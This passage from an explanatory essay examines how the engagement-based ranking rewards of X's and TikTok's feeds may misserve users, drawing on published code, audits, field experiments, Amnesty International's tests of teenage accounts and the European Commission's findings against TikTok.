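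The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that Twitter did not release the trained models or the data behind them. Outsiders could see how much weight a predicted reply carried, but not which posts the models predicted people would reply to.

### What the 2026 releases added

X announced a new version of the code on 20 January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), it uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, adapted from the Grok-1 model built by Musk's company xAI. Musk promised a new release every four weeks, with notes on the changes. The new model has replaced much of the older system, but xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* describes the same basic design, in which the model predicts engagement and the final score is a weighted combination of the predictions.

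The January release left out the weights, according to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026). The weights are the part of the reward that people at X choose directly. Musk presented the release as a victory for transparency and conceded that "the algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements". Researchers told Engadget that the release did not offer the kind of transparency they need to understand how X works. On 15 May, xAI added a version that outsiders could run from end to end.

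A later release, covered by 15 August in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026), does contain weights. The fullest account of them is *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, but its details are less certain than an official description because a blogger read the code with the help of AI. The model now makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like is still worth 0.5, but the weight for a reply has fallen to 5. Copying a link to the post is worth 20, a report is worth −234, and each second spent looking at the post is worth 0.004.

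The weights apply to the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take each action, not to a count of what others have done, so people who calculated that one report cancels 468 likes misread them. According to comments in the code, the weights also allow for how common each action is. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability would hardly affect the score without a large multiplier. The 40 to 1 ratio between the weights for copying a link and liking therefore doesn't mean that X considers a copied link 40 times as valuable.

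X also adjusts the sum to get the final score. It multiplies the sum by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and for replies and reposts from accounts they do. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%. Another step spreads out similar posts. These adjustments all affect what people see, but none depends on how the viewer reacts.

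The published ranker's model learns to predict single actions, people set the weights, and no part of the formula adds up rewards over a sequence of visits. The ranker is therefore not trained by reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The closest thing to it in the August code is a bandit for choosing which little-seen posts to try out, which is switched off by default. X has published only parts of its system and may use reinforcement learning elsewhere, but the effects described below don't require it.

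### Did people want the posts?

A ranked feed can be angrier than a chronological one and still give people what they want, because some users might prefer the angriest posts from the accounts they follow. To find out whether users wanted the posts they were shown, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked them about individual posts. They report the results in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit whose hypotheses and analysis they registered in advance.

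Between 11 and 27 February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults through a website for paid online tasks. Participants had to follow at least 50 accounts and visit Twitter several times in a typical week. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed while a screen hid them from the person. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these posts, shuffled together.

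For every post, they rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed and how the post made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see posts like it. If a post was political, they rated it from far left to far right, judged whether its author was hostile to the other side, and said whether the post made them feel better or worse about each side. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological posts in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

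| Outcome | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all posts | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political posts | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger, all posts | +0.27 |
| Reader's anger, political posts | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
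| Wanting such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues expected the ranked posts to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms use A/B tests to find rankings that bring users back. This was the only one of their five hypotheses that failed. The ranked posts made people slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The results on stated preference support a narrower complaint than critics usually make. Overall, users said they wanted the ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones. They preferred the chronological feed's selection only for political posts. Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking increased the time people spent on the site, so the reward was misspecified for its users mainly for political posts.

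The participants were younger than American Twitter users overall (53% were under 35, compared with 33% in a national survey) and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). They also rated about twenty posts in a row, whereas someone scrolling would have skipped many of them. But the main results did not depend on participants' own reading of the posts, because GPT-4's ratings of the emotions and hostility expressed in the posts were similar. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the ranking favoured emotional and toxic posts.

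### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then simulated a different reward. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more like it, then kept each user's ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. They had not preregistered this exploratory analysis. The posts in the resulting feed were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in Twitter's ranking.

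The new feed contained fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much hostility towards the other side as before. Suppose a left-wing user sees a right-wing post mocking the left and a left-wing post mocking the right. If she rejects the first and welcomes the second, the new feed drops only the first. This halves the total hostility but leaves the post that mocks her opponents. The new feed also had no detectable effect on how people felt about either side.

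This fits poorly with the divided-user model described earlier, in which engagement reflects impulses and surveys reflect considered wishes. Users' preference for political allies seems to be partly considered rather than purely impulsive. If so, ranking by stated preference would serve users better by their own account but do little for a society that wants them to hear from their opponents.

The simulation may exaggerate the problem, though. It could choose from only about twenty posts, and Twitter's ranking had already picked roughly half of those for engagement. Users might welcome a civil post from an opponent if the pool included one. Milli and colleagues also tried adding a social goal to the users' own, but only to break ties between posts that a user wanted equally. Favouring posts that were not hostile to the other side greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of posts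 from the user's own side.

### The trouble with replies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined people's values instead of their opinions of single posts. In September and October 2024, the team surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in posts. The team correlated each user's ranking of values with the values in posts from accounts the user followed, and then with the values that made X more likely to promote one of those posts into "For you".

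The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But what X promoted from those accounts was negatively correlated with their values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second study again found a mismatch for Democrats, but a very slight match for Republicans. Posts from strangers can't explain these results, as they could in a comparison of whole feeds, because the analysis included only accounts people had chosen to follow.

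People mostly liked and reposted things that agreed with their values, but their values were barely correlated with those of the posts they replied to (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Epstein and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, and X treats the replies as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts.

The explanation fits the 2023 weights, but the evidence for it is limited. The team had value labels for 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement overall. If that share holds in the labelled data, the finding about replies is based on about 65 replies. The study was also observational, and the team says the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the result by reporting that users are more likely to engage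 with content they disagree with, since likes and reposts showed the opposite.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested a remedy in which people chose the values a tool used to reorder their feeds. The resulting order was uncorrelated with X's. This shows that the choice of reward strongly affects which posts come first, but it doesn't show that people would be happier with the reordered feeds after a month. Epstein himself warned in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that such feeds could become echo chambers.

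X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, agreed with much of the diagnosis in a post. He said the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts written to provoke, and that X had known angry replies led people to see more ragebait. The previous month, he said, X had given the predictor a 15-fold boost for friends' posts, which cut ragebait "by order of magnitude".

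*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a smaller change. When the viewer and the poster follow each other, the code adds a bonus of 15 to the reply weight of 5 for original posts, raising it fourfold to 20. In the earlier example, counting only likes, replies and reports at the August weights, the politician's post would score about 0.27, or 0.20 if the user did not follow the politician. The friend's photo would score 0.15 without the bonus and 0.30 with it. So the bonus could plausibly push many quarrels with strangers down the feed. But X has published no measurements to support Bier's figure, and the bonus still applies equally to friendly and angry replies.

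Some people on X have also deliberately exploited the reward on replies. X shares revenue with popular posters, and groups of them had formed "reply rings" to answer one another. VentureBeat reports that Bier announced that replies would no longer count towards these payments. The reply rings were reward hacking by users, much like the full stops that once counted as comments on Facebook.

### Seven weeks with the ranking on or off

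Neither audit could show whether the feed changes people's opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment run without X's cooperation. In July 2023 the polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who completed the opening survey, 4,965 also completed the closing one.

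Before the experiment, about 76% of participants used the ranked feed and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning the ranking off in the first group and of turning it on in the second. The table gives both effects in percentage points.

| Outcome | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
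| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column are. The sizes of the effects of turning the ranking on are uncertain. The 4.7-point effect on policy priorities, which covered issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, could be anything from 0.7 to 8.7 points. The evidence is stronger for a single index of all the questions on policy and current events, which moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (p = 0.004). The shift seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test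 this reliably.

Turning on the ranking had no detectable effect on which party people supported, how they felt about the other party, or their well-being. Seven weeks may be long enough to influence someone's view of a current court case but not their party loyalty.

The team also recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. The average post had 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological one. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3%. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common, and posts from political activists 27% more common. Entertainment posts were also more common, so the ranking did not favour only political content.

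### Why turning it off changed nothing

Turning the ranked feed on appeared to make people more conservative, but turning it off had no detectable effect. A small sample probably doesn't explain the difference, since about 3,760 people took part in the test of turning the ranking off, three times as many as in the test of turning it on.

Gauthier and colleagues point to the accounts people follow. Suppose someone turns on the ranked feed, sees a conservative activist they had never heard of and follows him. If they later return to the chronological feed, they will still see his posts. The chronological feed was supposed to show what the user would see without the ranking, but the ranking has changed it.

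The team tested this by comparing people's chronological feeds, including those of people who were using the ranked feed. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (a relative increase of 60%) in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed than in those of people who had stayed with the chronological one. There was no such difference before the experiment. People who turned the ranking off kept following much the same kinds of accounts.

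The evidence for this mechanism is good but rests on smaller samples than the evidence for effects on opinion. In the test of turning the ranking on, the researchers could check the followed accounts of only 556 people. The share who followed a conservative account rose from 8.0% to 11.7%, a difference of about ten people. Nobody in the experiment turned the ranking on and later turned it off, so the researchers inferred the persistence from different groups.

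Users in those groups had chosen their original feeds. Those who used the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated and read more hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who choose to avoid a ranked feed may also differ in ways no survey recorded. For instance, they might notice a ranked feed's suggestions more because they are less used to them.

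If followed accounts do carry the effect, the null results from Meta's 2020 experiments are easier to explain. Those experiments switched off a ranking that most people had used for years and that might already have influenced whom they followed. The null results therefore can't rule out an earlier effect from turning the ranking on. They also don't show that Facebook's ranking had changed anyone's politics, because nobody has tested turning it on there.

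The same problem affects the audits that use a chronological feed as their baseline. Milli and colleagues acknowledged that Twitter's ranking might have shaped whom their participants followed. If so, some of the anger in the chronological posts could be an earlier effect of the ranking, and the audit would understate the ranking's total effect on anger.

The X experiment is also among the better evidence that a live recommender can cause preference shift. The ranked feed changed some opinions. It also changed which accounts people followed, and so what they would see later. These effects did not require long-term planning, since X's ranking formula scores one post at a time. But the 2026 version also predicts how likely the viewer is to follow the post's author, so the score can now reflect an action with lasting effects.

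### Separating the reward from the rest of the ranking

Gauthier and colleagues show the overall effect of X's ranked feed. In 2023 that feed reordered posts from followed accounts and added posts from strangers, and changing the reward alone would not have stopped it from adding them. None of the published weights is specific to politics. The conservative tilt could have come from what people engaged with, from the supply of posts, or from choices by X's owner that were not visible in the code.

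A critic quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that Musk would not need to order a right-wing slant, because right-wing populists draw many reactions and the model learns to promote whatever draws reactions. Gauthier and colleagues mention an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Musk bought the company. This makes it less likely that Musk's intervention is the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out that he added to the slant.

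In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of hostile political posts on X users. As Gauthier and colleagues describe it, a browser extension moved posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes and hostility towards the other party either up or down in X's ranked feed. This changed affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one. Because participants were still using the ranked feed, the experiment separated the effect of these posts from that of switching to a chronological feed.

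In the other X experiment, by contrast, affective polarisation did not change, perhaps because switching feeds changes many things at once. People who turned the ranking on saw more posts from activists, but also more entertainment and far fewer news reports, and the effects on their feelings about the other party could have cancelled out. Piccardi's team specifically changed the prominence of the posts most likely to affect those feelings. Its result is therefore more useful for predicting what would happen if X made hostile posts less prominent, while the Gauthier experiment better shows what X's feed did in 2023.

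Even the reranking experiment did not test a reward, because the researchers chose which posts to move. A new reward would also change what X's model learned from later reactions and, in time, what people wrote. All of this research also predates the 2026 code. Milli and colleagues collected their posts before Twitter published its weights, and Epstein's team collected its feeds more than a year before X announced the Grok-based ranker. The reply weight in the August code is well under half its 2023 value, so a new audit could find less anger in the feed, or just as much for other reasons.

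X could settle much of this by giving random groups of users different reply weights and keeping everything else the same. It could then ask each group which posts they had wanted to see, and check after several months which accounts they followed. If X ran an A/B test before it introduced the bonus for friends' posts, it already has part of the answer.

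## TikTok: viewing time, narrowing feeds and the legal case against them

TikTok can learn from people who never like, comment or follow. Its main feed, "For You", plays one short video at a time, so TikTok can measure a reaction to each one, even if the viewer swipes it away after two seconds. YouTube's engineers left unclicked suggestions out of training because users had probably not noticed them, but someone who swipes past a playing video has noticed it. Short videos also produce more of these reactions per hour than long ones.

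One reason viewing time is a poor guide to what people want is that they can't watch a video without adding to it, even if they dislike the video. They can at least choose not to press like. In November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, provisionally concluded that TikTok gives viewing time more weight than users' requests to see less of something, and suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal.

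### The leaked formula

Much of what outsiders know about TikTok's reward comes from an internal document that The New York Times described in December 2021. Engineers in Beijing had written it for colleagues without technical training. An employee who was disturbed by the app's tendency to push users towards "sad" videos leaked it, and TikTok confirmed that it was genuine. Gizmodo reproduced the formula, which gives every video a score for ranking:

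score = P_like × V_like + P_comment × V_comment + E_playtime × V_playtime + P_play × V_play

The Times did not define the terms. Gizmodo took them to include the number of likes and comments a video already has. *What Makes TikTok Tick* reads P as a predicted probability, E as an estimate and V as the value TikTok places on the action, so the sum estimates the value of showing a given video to a given user. The second reading is more plausible because it matches the formulas at Facebook and X. If it is right, TikTok's ranker was another value model, with expected viewing time as one of its four terms.

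The published formula does not give values for the weights, V. In July 2021 The Wall Street Journal had tried to find out which signals mattered most by running more than 100 automated accounts with assigned interests, such as yoga or forestry. TikTok identified most of these interests in less than two hours. The reporters concluded that viewing time, repeat viewings and pauses carried the most weight. This is weaker evidence than a list of weights, because the reporters had to infer it from the recommendations.

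The document is more explicit about goals. Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind* lists four: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". A flowchart put daily active users at the top, as the main metric, and below it the two main things that determine it, time spent and retention (whether people come back). But the formula's only evidence of "user value" is what users do.

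The document also suggested that TikTok might raise the scores of creators whose videos a user had watched before, and lower the scores of videos that openly asked for likes. The second adjustment is a defence against reward hacking by creators. TikTok might also lower the score of a category that the user had already watched that day, to prevent boredom. This last adjustment could interrupt a run of sad videos, but engineers who judged it by its effect on retention would have no reason to strengthen it for a user who kept watching such videos.

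Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the document for The Times, called the design "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". According to FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021), he attributed TikTok's advantage to its huge volume of data and highly engaged users, and said the document gave little detail about how TikTok makes its predictions. The document described its formula as "highly simplified", and TikTok may have changed the real formula many times since.

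### Training while people scroll

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), a paper by engineers at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, describes a system that learns much faster than the YouTube recommender whose logs arrived every few hours. The engineers designed it to keep training after it goes live because a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next. One stream of data records what users do, such as clicking or liking, and another holds the information the model uses to make its predictions. A program matches the two into training examples, even if the user acts days later, and the model trains on the examples as they arrive.

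The training machines must then send model updates to the machines that serve users. Copying the whole model would take too long because it occupies several terabytes. Most of it is separate lists of numbers for individual users and items, and only a small share of these change in any short period. Monolith copies the changed lists every few minutes and the rest of the network, which holds the patterns shared by all users, once a day. New data about one person or video can therefore affect recommendations within minutes.

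The engineers first measured the benefit on a public dataset with a week of advertisement clicks. They trained a model on the first five days and kept updating it through the last two. They measured how often the model scored a randomly chosen advertisement that was clicked above one that was not. This was 79.66% with updates every five hours and 79.80% with updates every half hour, compared with about 79.4% for a model that stopped learning after the fifth day. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved the same measure by 14% to 18% on each of seven days.

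Both tests measure how well a model predicts behaviour. Better predictions of viewing time help users only to the extent that viewing time reflects what they want. If viewing time overstates someone's interest in sad videos, continuous training can lead the app to show them more sad videos before they have closed it.

Monolith's connection to TikTok's own feed is uncertain. The paper names one product that uses the system, BytePlus Recommend, and mentions short-video ranking only as a typical use. One of the production models in its tests uses separate parts to predict different kinds of behaviour, as the leaked formula would require, but many recommenders have this structure.

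It is also not publicly known how far the main feed relies on reinforcement learning. Neither the leaked formula nor *Monolith* involves it in the strict sense. The formula adds up predictions about one video at a time, and Monolith's models learn from recorded reactions. TikTok could pursue "long-term user value" by training a policy on returns over whole sessions, or by running A/B tests and keeping whatever brings people back. Its Chinese rival Kuaishou has published a reinforcement-learning system with viewing time in the reward, so the method is practical for this kind of app, although a feed can also narrow without reinforcement learning.

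### How a distressing video gains points

People stop on a video for many reasons. A teenager may watch a clip about self-harm to the end because she finds it funny, because it frightens her, or because it describes how she feels. The system logs the same viewing time in each case.

This invented example uses the leaked formula with made-up values: 10 for a like, 20 for a comment, 1 for each second of viewing and 2 for playing the video at all. At first the model predicts that the user will prefer a comedy clip to a sad video. She then lingers over several sad videos without giving any of them a like, and the model updates its predictions.

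| Prediction | Value | Comedy clip | Sad video, before | Sad video, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Chance of a comment | 20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Seconds watched | 1 | 9 | 8 | 14 |
| Chance of playing | 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| **Score** | | **12.0** | **10.0** | **16.2** |

The sad video now ranks first, although she is still much more likely to like the comedy clip. Nearly all of the increase in its score comes from six extra seconds of viewing. The next sad video gives her another chance to linger, and if she does, the feedback loop continues.

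The leaked formula also has no negative term, whereas X's published code subtracts points for predicted reports and negative feedback. TikTok does have a "not interested" button, so its real formula may well include a penalty. In the example, suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that the user will press the button on the sad video and no chance for the comedy clip. With a penalty of −20, the sad video loses 2 points but still ranks higher, with 14.2 points to 12. The penalty would have to be below −42 to reverse the order. Whether a user's request to see less changes the ranking therefore depends on the size of the penalty, which TikTok sets.

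### Amnesty International's test accounts

Amnesty International has run the best-documented tests of this loop. For *Driven Into the Darkness* (2023), its researchers created 40 automated accounts registered as 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya. They analysed all 20 American accounts but only 11 of the Kenyan ones. Each account scrolled for just under an hour a day for ten days. The accounts followed four scripts that simulated different levels of interest in mental health, rewatching videos that matched certain words or hashtags and skipping the rest.

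After five to six hours, almost half of the videos that TikTok showed to the accounts with an interest in mental health were about mental health and potentially harmful. For the accounts with no such interest, the share was about a tenth of that, or roughly one video in twenty. Researchers also reviewed 540 of the videos by hand and judged 17% of those from the first hour and 44% of those from the tenth to be potentially harmful.

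The feeds narrowed faster when people operated the accounts. Researchers scrolled for an hour on new accounts in three countries and rewatched videos related to mental health.

| Account | When the feed had narrowed | What it then contained |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | After 12 minutes | 58% about anxiety, depression, self-harm or suicide, and potentially harmful |
| United States | From the 20th video, in under 3 minutes | 57% about mental health problems |
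| Kenya | After 20 minutes | 72% about mental health struggles |

None of the mental health videos came from a professional or a recognised mental health organisation. During the hour, the American account received at least nine posts that romanticised, normalised or encouraged suicide.

Amnesty International repeated the manual test in France for *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025). It again registered three accounts as 13-year-olds. A researcher watched posts about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else. Videos about sadness or disillusionment appeared within five minutes, before the researcher had shown any preference. Amnesty reports that within 15 to 20 minutes, all three feeds consisted almost entirely of videos related to mental health, and up to half of the content was depressive. Two of the three feeds showed videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes.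 After three to four hours, the accounts had received videos that romanticised suicide.

These tests are strong evidence that viewing behaviour alone can narrow a feed. As far as Amnesty describes them, the accounts signalled their interest only by rewatching some videos and skipping others. The comparison accounts show that TikTok does not give every 13-year-old this much depressive content. The speed of the change is not evidence that the feed runs on Monolith, because a model can also react within a session if its inputs include the user's recent views, as they did in YouTube's REINFORCE recommender.

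It is harder to say how many children have feeds like these. The accounts rewatched almost every relevant video and skipped nearly everything else, and few children are so consistent. Amnesty argues that a real child would get such a feed faster, since a person can tell which videos are relevant better than a script that searches for keywords. The manual tests support this, but the person in those tests was also trying to send a clear signal. Someone who watches two sad videos between football and cookery videos gives TikTok a much weaker signal.

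The tests also measured only how quickly a feed narrows. Unlike the YouTube experiment with counterfactual bots, they did not include a change of interest, so the results do not show how quickly a teenager could leave a depressive feed by watching something else.

Automated accounts can't show how a feed affects someone's mood, so Amnesty relied on interviews for evidence of harm. "Luis", a 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder, estimated that 80% of his feed was about mental health when he felt low. He said that a video that caught his attention would come back "even if you don't like it", and that he would watch it again because it seemed familiar. Maëlle, an 18-year-old in France, was struggling after being bullied when she installed the app to share funny videos with a friend. Her path to videos about depression and self-harm began with a sad song that kept returning to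 her feed.

These accounts fit the mechanism closely, but they can't establish how often the mechanism leaves people worse off. Low mood can lead people to watch sad videos, and sad videos can lower mood. Both may have happened to Luis. Amnesty also worked with families who had already concluded that TikTok had harmed their children. Eleven French families are suing the company, including the parents of two 15-year-old girls who died by suicide.

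Real viewing histories would help to establish how common such feeds are. TikTok lets people export a file of every video it has recommended to them, and Amnesty downloaded one for a test account. If a large and varied group of users donated their files, researchers could count how many feeds narrowed in this way and estimate how long it took. Viewing times would be approximate, because Amnesty had to infer how long the account watched each video from the gap before the next one. It treated gaps of up to five minutes as viewing, a rule that would also count the time when a user put the phone down for four minutes. Donors would also differ from people who decline, and a teenager in distress may be among the least likely to volunteer.

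### Asking to see less

TikTok users who want a different feed can press "not interested" or refresh the feed to start again. TikTok also has "dispersion" models that are meant to prevent long runs of similar videos.

In a Harris Institute poll of 1,000 people aged 13 to 25 in France, which Amnesty commissioned in late 2024, 69% said they had tried to avoid harmful content on social media, but only one in five said they had succeeded. More than eight in ten said they spent too much or far too much time on social media, so by their own account, the time they spent overstated its value to them. The poll covered all platforms, not just TikTok, and did not test whether any particular button worked.

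The European Commission reached a more specific conclusion in its investigation of TikTok. Officials told reporters that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). They have kept their testing methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them, a reasonable precaution for a regulator, but one that prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

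Researchers could test the "not interested" button independently by adapting a method that Amnesty used in France. Amnesty's team used a phone to replay the history of one manual account, up to 387 videos, on a new account, watching each video for as long as the original account had. After a 30-minute wait, they collected at least 201 recommendations without reacting to any of them. Two such copies would give TikTok the same information about a user. If one of them also pressed "not interested" on every sad video, any consistent difference between the next 201 recommendations, over enough pairs, would be the effect of the button.

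Dispersion, by contrast, doesn't depend on a request from the user. TikTok acknowledges in its 2025 risk assessment for the EU that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being even if every video complies with its rules. Isola (2026) examines this assessment in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* and finds that TikTok never specifies how much repetition it tolerates. The limit matters because a rule that allowed one video in five on the same theme would still permit 40 sad videos in a session of 200. Dispersion also doesn't change the reward, so the model would still predict long viewing times for sad videos and rank them highly whenever the rule allowed it.

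TikTok rated the risk to users from their engagement with the platform as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Isola points out that the evidence for the lower rating does not measure dispersion. TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so a user could still receive a fifth permitted video on the same theme. TikTok measured its user controls by how many people had adopted them, which doesn't show whether the controls changed anyone's feed.

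TikTok may have much better evidence. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to the report, the company introduced changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022 at age 16. He had been watching a run of videos about sadness and suicide. American senators demanded answers from TikTok about the case in August 2026.

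A/B tests normally withhold a change from some users, but this group went without a safety feature. The report raises the question of how long a firm may run such a test once it has reason to think the feature protects people. If TikTok assigned the groups at random, comparing them would show how much the changes reduced runs of sad videos, but not whether they would have saved any particular person.

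### The Commission's findings on the recommender

The Commission opened its investigation in February 2024 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take effective measures against them. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches* lists the investigation's other subjects, including minors who misstate their age and researchers' access to data. The part on advertising ended in December 2025, when TikTok made binding commitments. In July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings on the safety of minors' accounts. IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that one concern was the public setting, which lets TikTok recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user.

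The European Commission's preliminary findings on the recommender followed on 6 November 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes the loop much as Amnesty did: the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

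*TikTok's algorithms deemed dangerous to mental health of EU users* (2026), published by Report, gives a fuller version of the Commission's announcement. The Commission alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess how its recommender may lead people into such runs of videos, and that its safeguards are ineffective. It says the measures to diversify the feed do not reduce repetition enough, and that the "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed because the recommender gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly.

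This official finding describes reward misspecification without using the term. It identifies a mismatch between the reward and the wishes of users who asked for less, the signal responsible, and a change to the reward. Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social network and, as far as they knew, the first such enforcement action anywhere.

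The Commission had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. It chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". This distinguishes the case from a dispute over moderation. If every video is acceptable by itself, removing videos can't solve the problem, and the Commission has to show that the sequence of videos causes the harm. The internal documents make the claim about viewing time more credible than an inference from test accounts. But the Commission has not published them, so nobody outside the case can judge how large the imbalance is.

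TikTok rejects the findings. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* quotes a spokesperson who told Reuters that the Commission had made "a series of statements that are fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented how the platform is built. The spokesperson also said that TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. That control is the point in dispute, and the quoted statement includes no figures on its effect.

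The findings are preliminary. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, TikTok can respond, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services and may then issue a non-compliance decision. The maximum fine is 6% of the company's annual worldwide turnover.

### What would replace viewing time

Disabling viewing time would remove the signal that narrowed the feeds in Amnesty's tests. In the earlier example, the comedy clip's score would fall to 3.0 and the sad video's to 2.2, so the comedy clip would rank first again.

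Leaving viewing time out of the score would not help a user who both watches and likes sad videos. If her predicted chance of liking one rose from 4% to 15%, its score without viewing time would be 3.3, and it would again come first. The Commission cites both liking and watching as examples of interactions that the system wrongly treats as positive signs. A person who likes a video about an eating disorder may be expressing sympathy, or may want more videos like it while she is ill and later wish she had never seen them.

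Disabling viewing time would also give more weight to the remaining signals, which in the leaked formula are mostly likes and comments. When Facebook shifted its reward from passive viewing towards interaction in 2018, publishers and political parties responded with posts that started arguments. TikTok's users may behave differently, but banning one engagement signal could move the problem to another. The Commission's request that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences is meant to prevent this, and matters at least as much as disabling viewing time.

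Amnesty wants TikTok to stop inferring interests and moods from viewing, and to personalise feeds only from interests that people deliberately enter. It accepts that this would have drawbacks. Explicit preferences are much scarcer than viewing data, so new users would have to choose subjects or wait longer for a feed that suits them. People who enjoy TikTok because it finds things they would never have asked for could reasonably see this as a loss.

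A less drastic option would be to keep using viewing time for most subjects but ignore it for sensitive ones. This depends on identifying sensitive subjects reliably, and Facebook's civic rule shows how such limits can fail when software misses many of the relevant posts. The Commission's examples show the difficulty, since a video of someone's lunch becomes a problem only for certain people and after many repetitions.

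The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. As Martin describes it, the wording is much weaker than the remedy for TikTok. A platform that gave survey answers a tiny weight would no longer be relying solely on engagement, even if viewing time still decided almost every ranking.

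### Addictive design and the verdict against Meta and YouTube

The Commission's other major complaint is about how much people use TikTok. In preliminary findings of 6 February 2026, it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications as well as the personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It argued that a constant supply of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive behaviour.

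It also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. How often people open the app is close to the retention that the leaked document described as a goal, so the company could see a rise in visits as success while the regulator sees it as a warning. We can't tell which is right from the number of visits alone.

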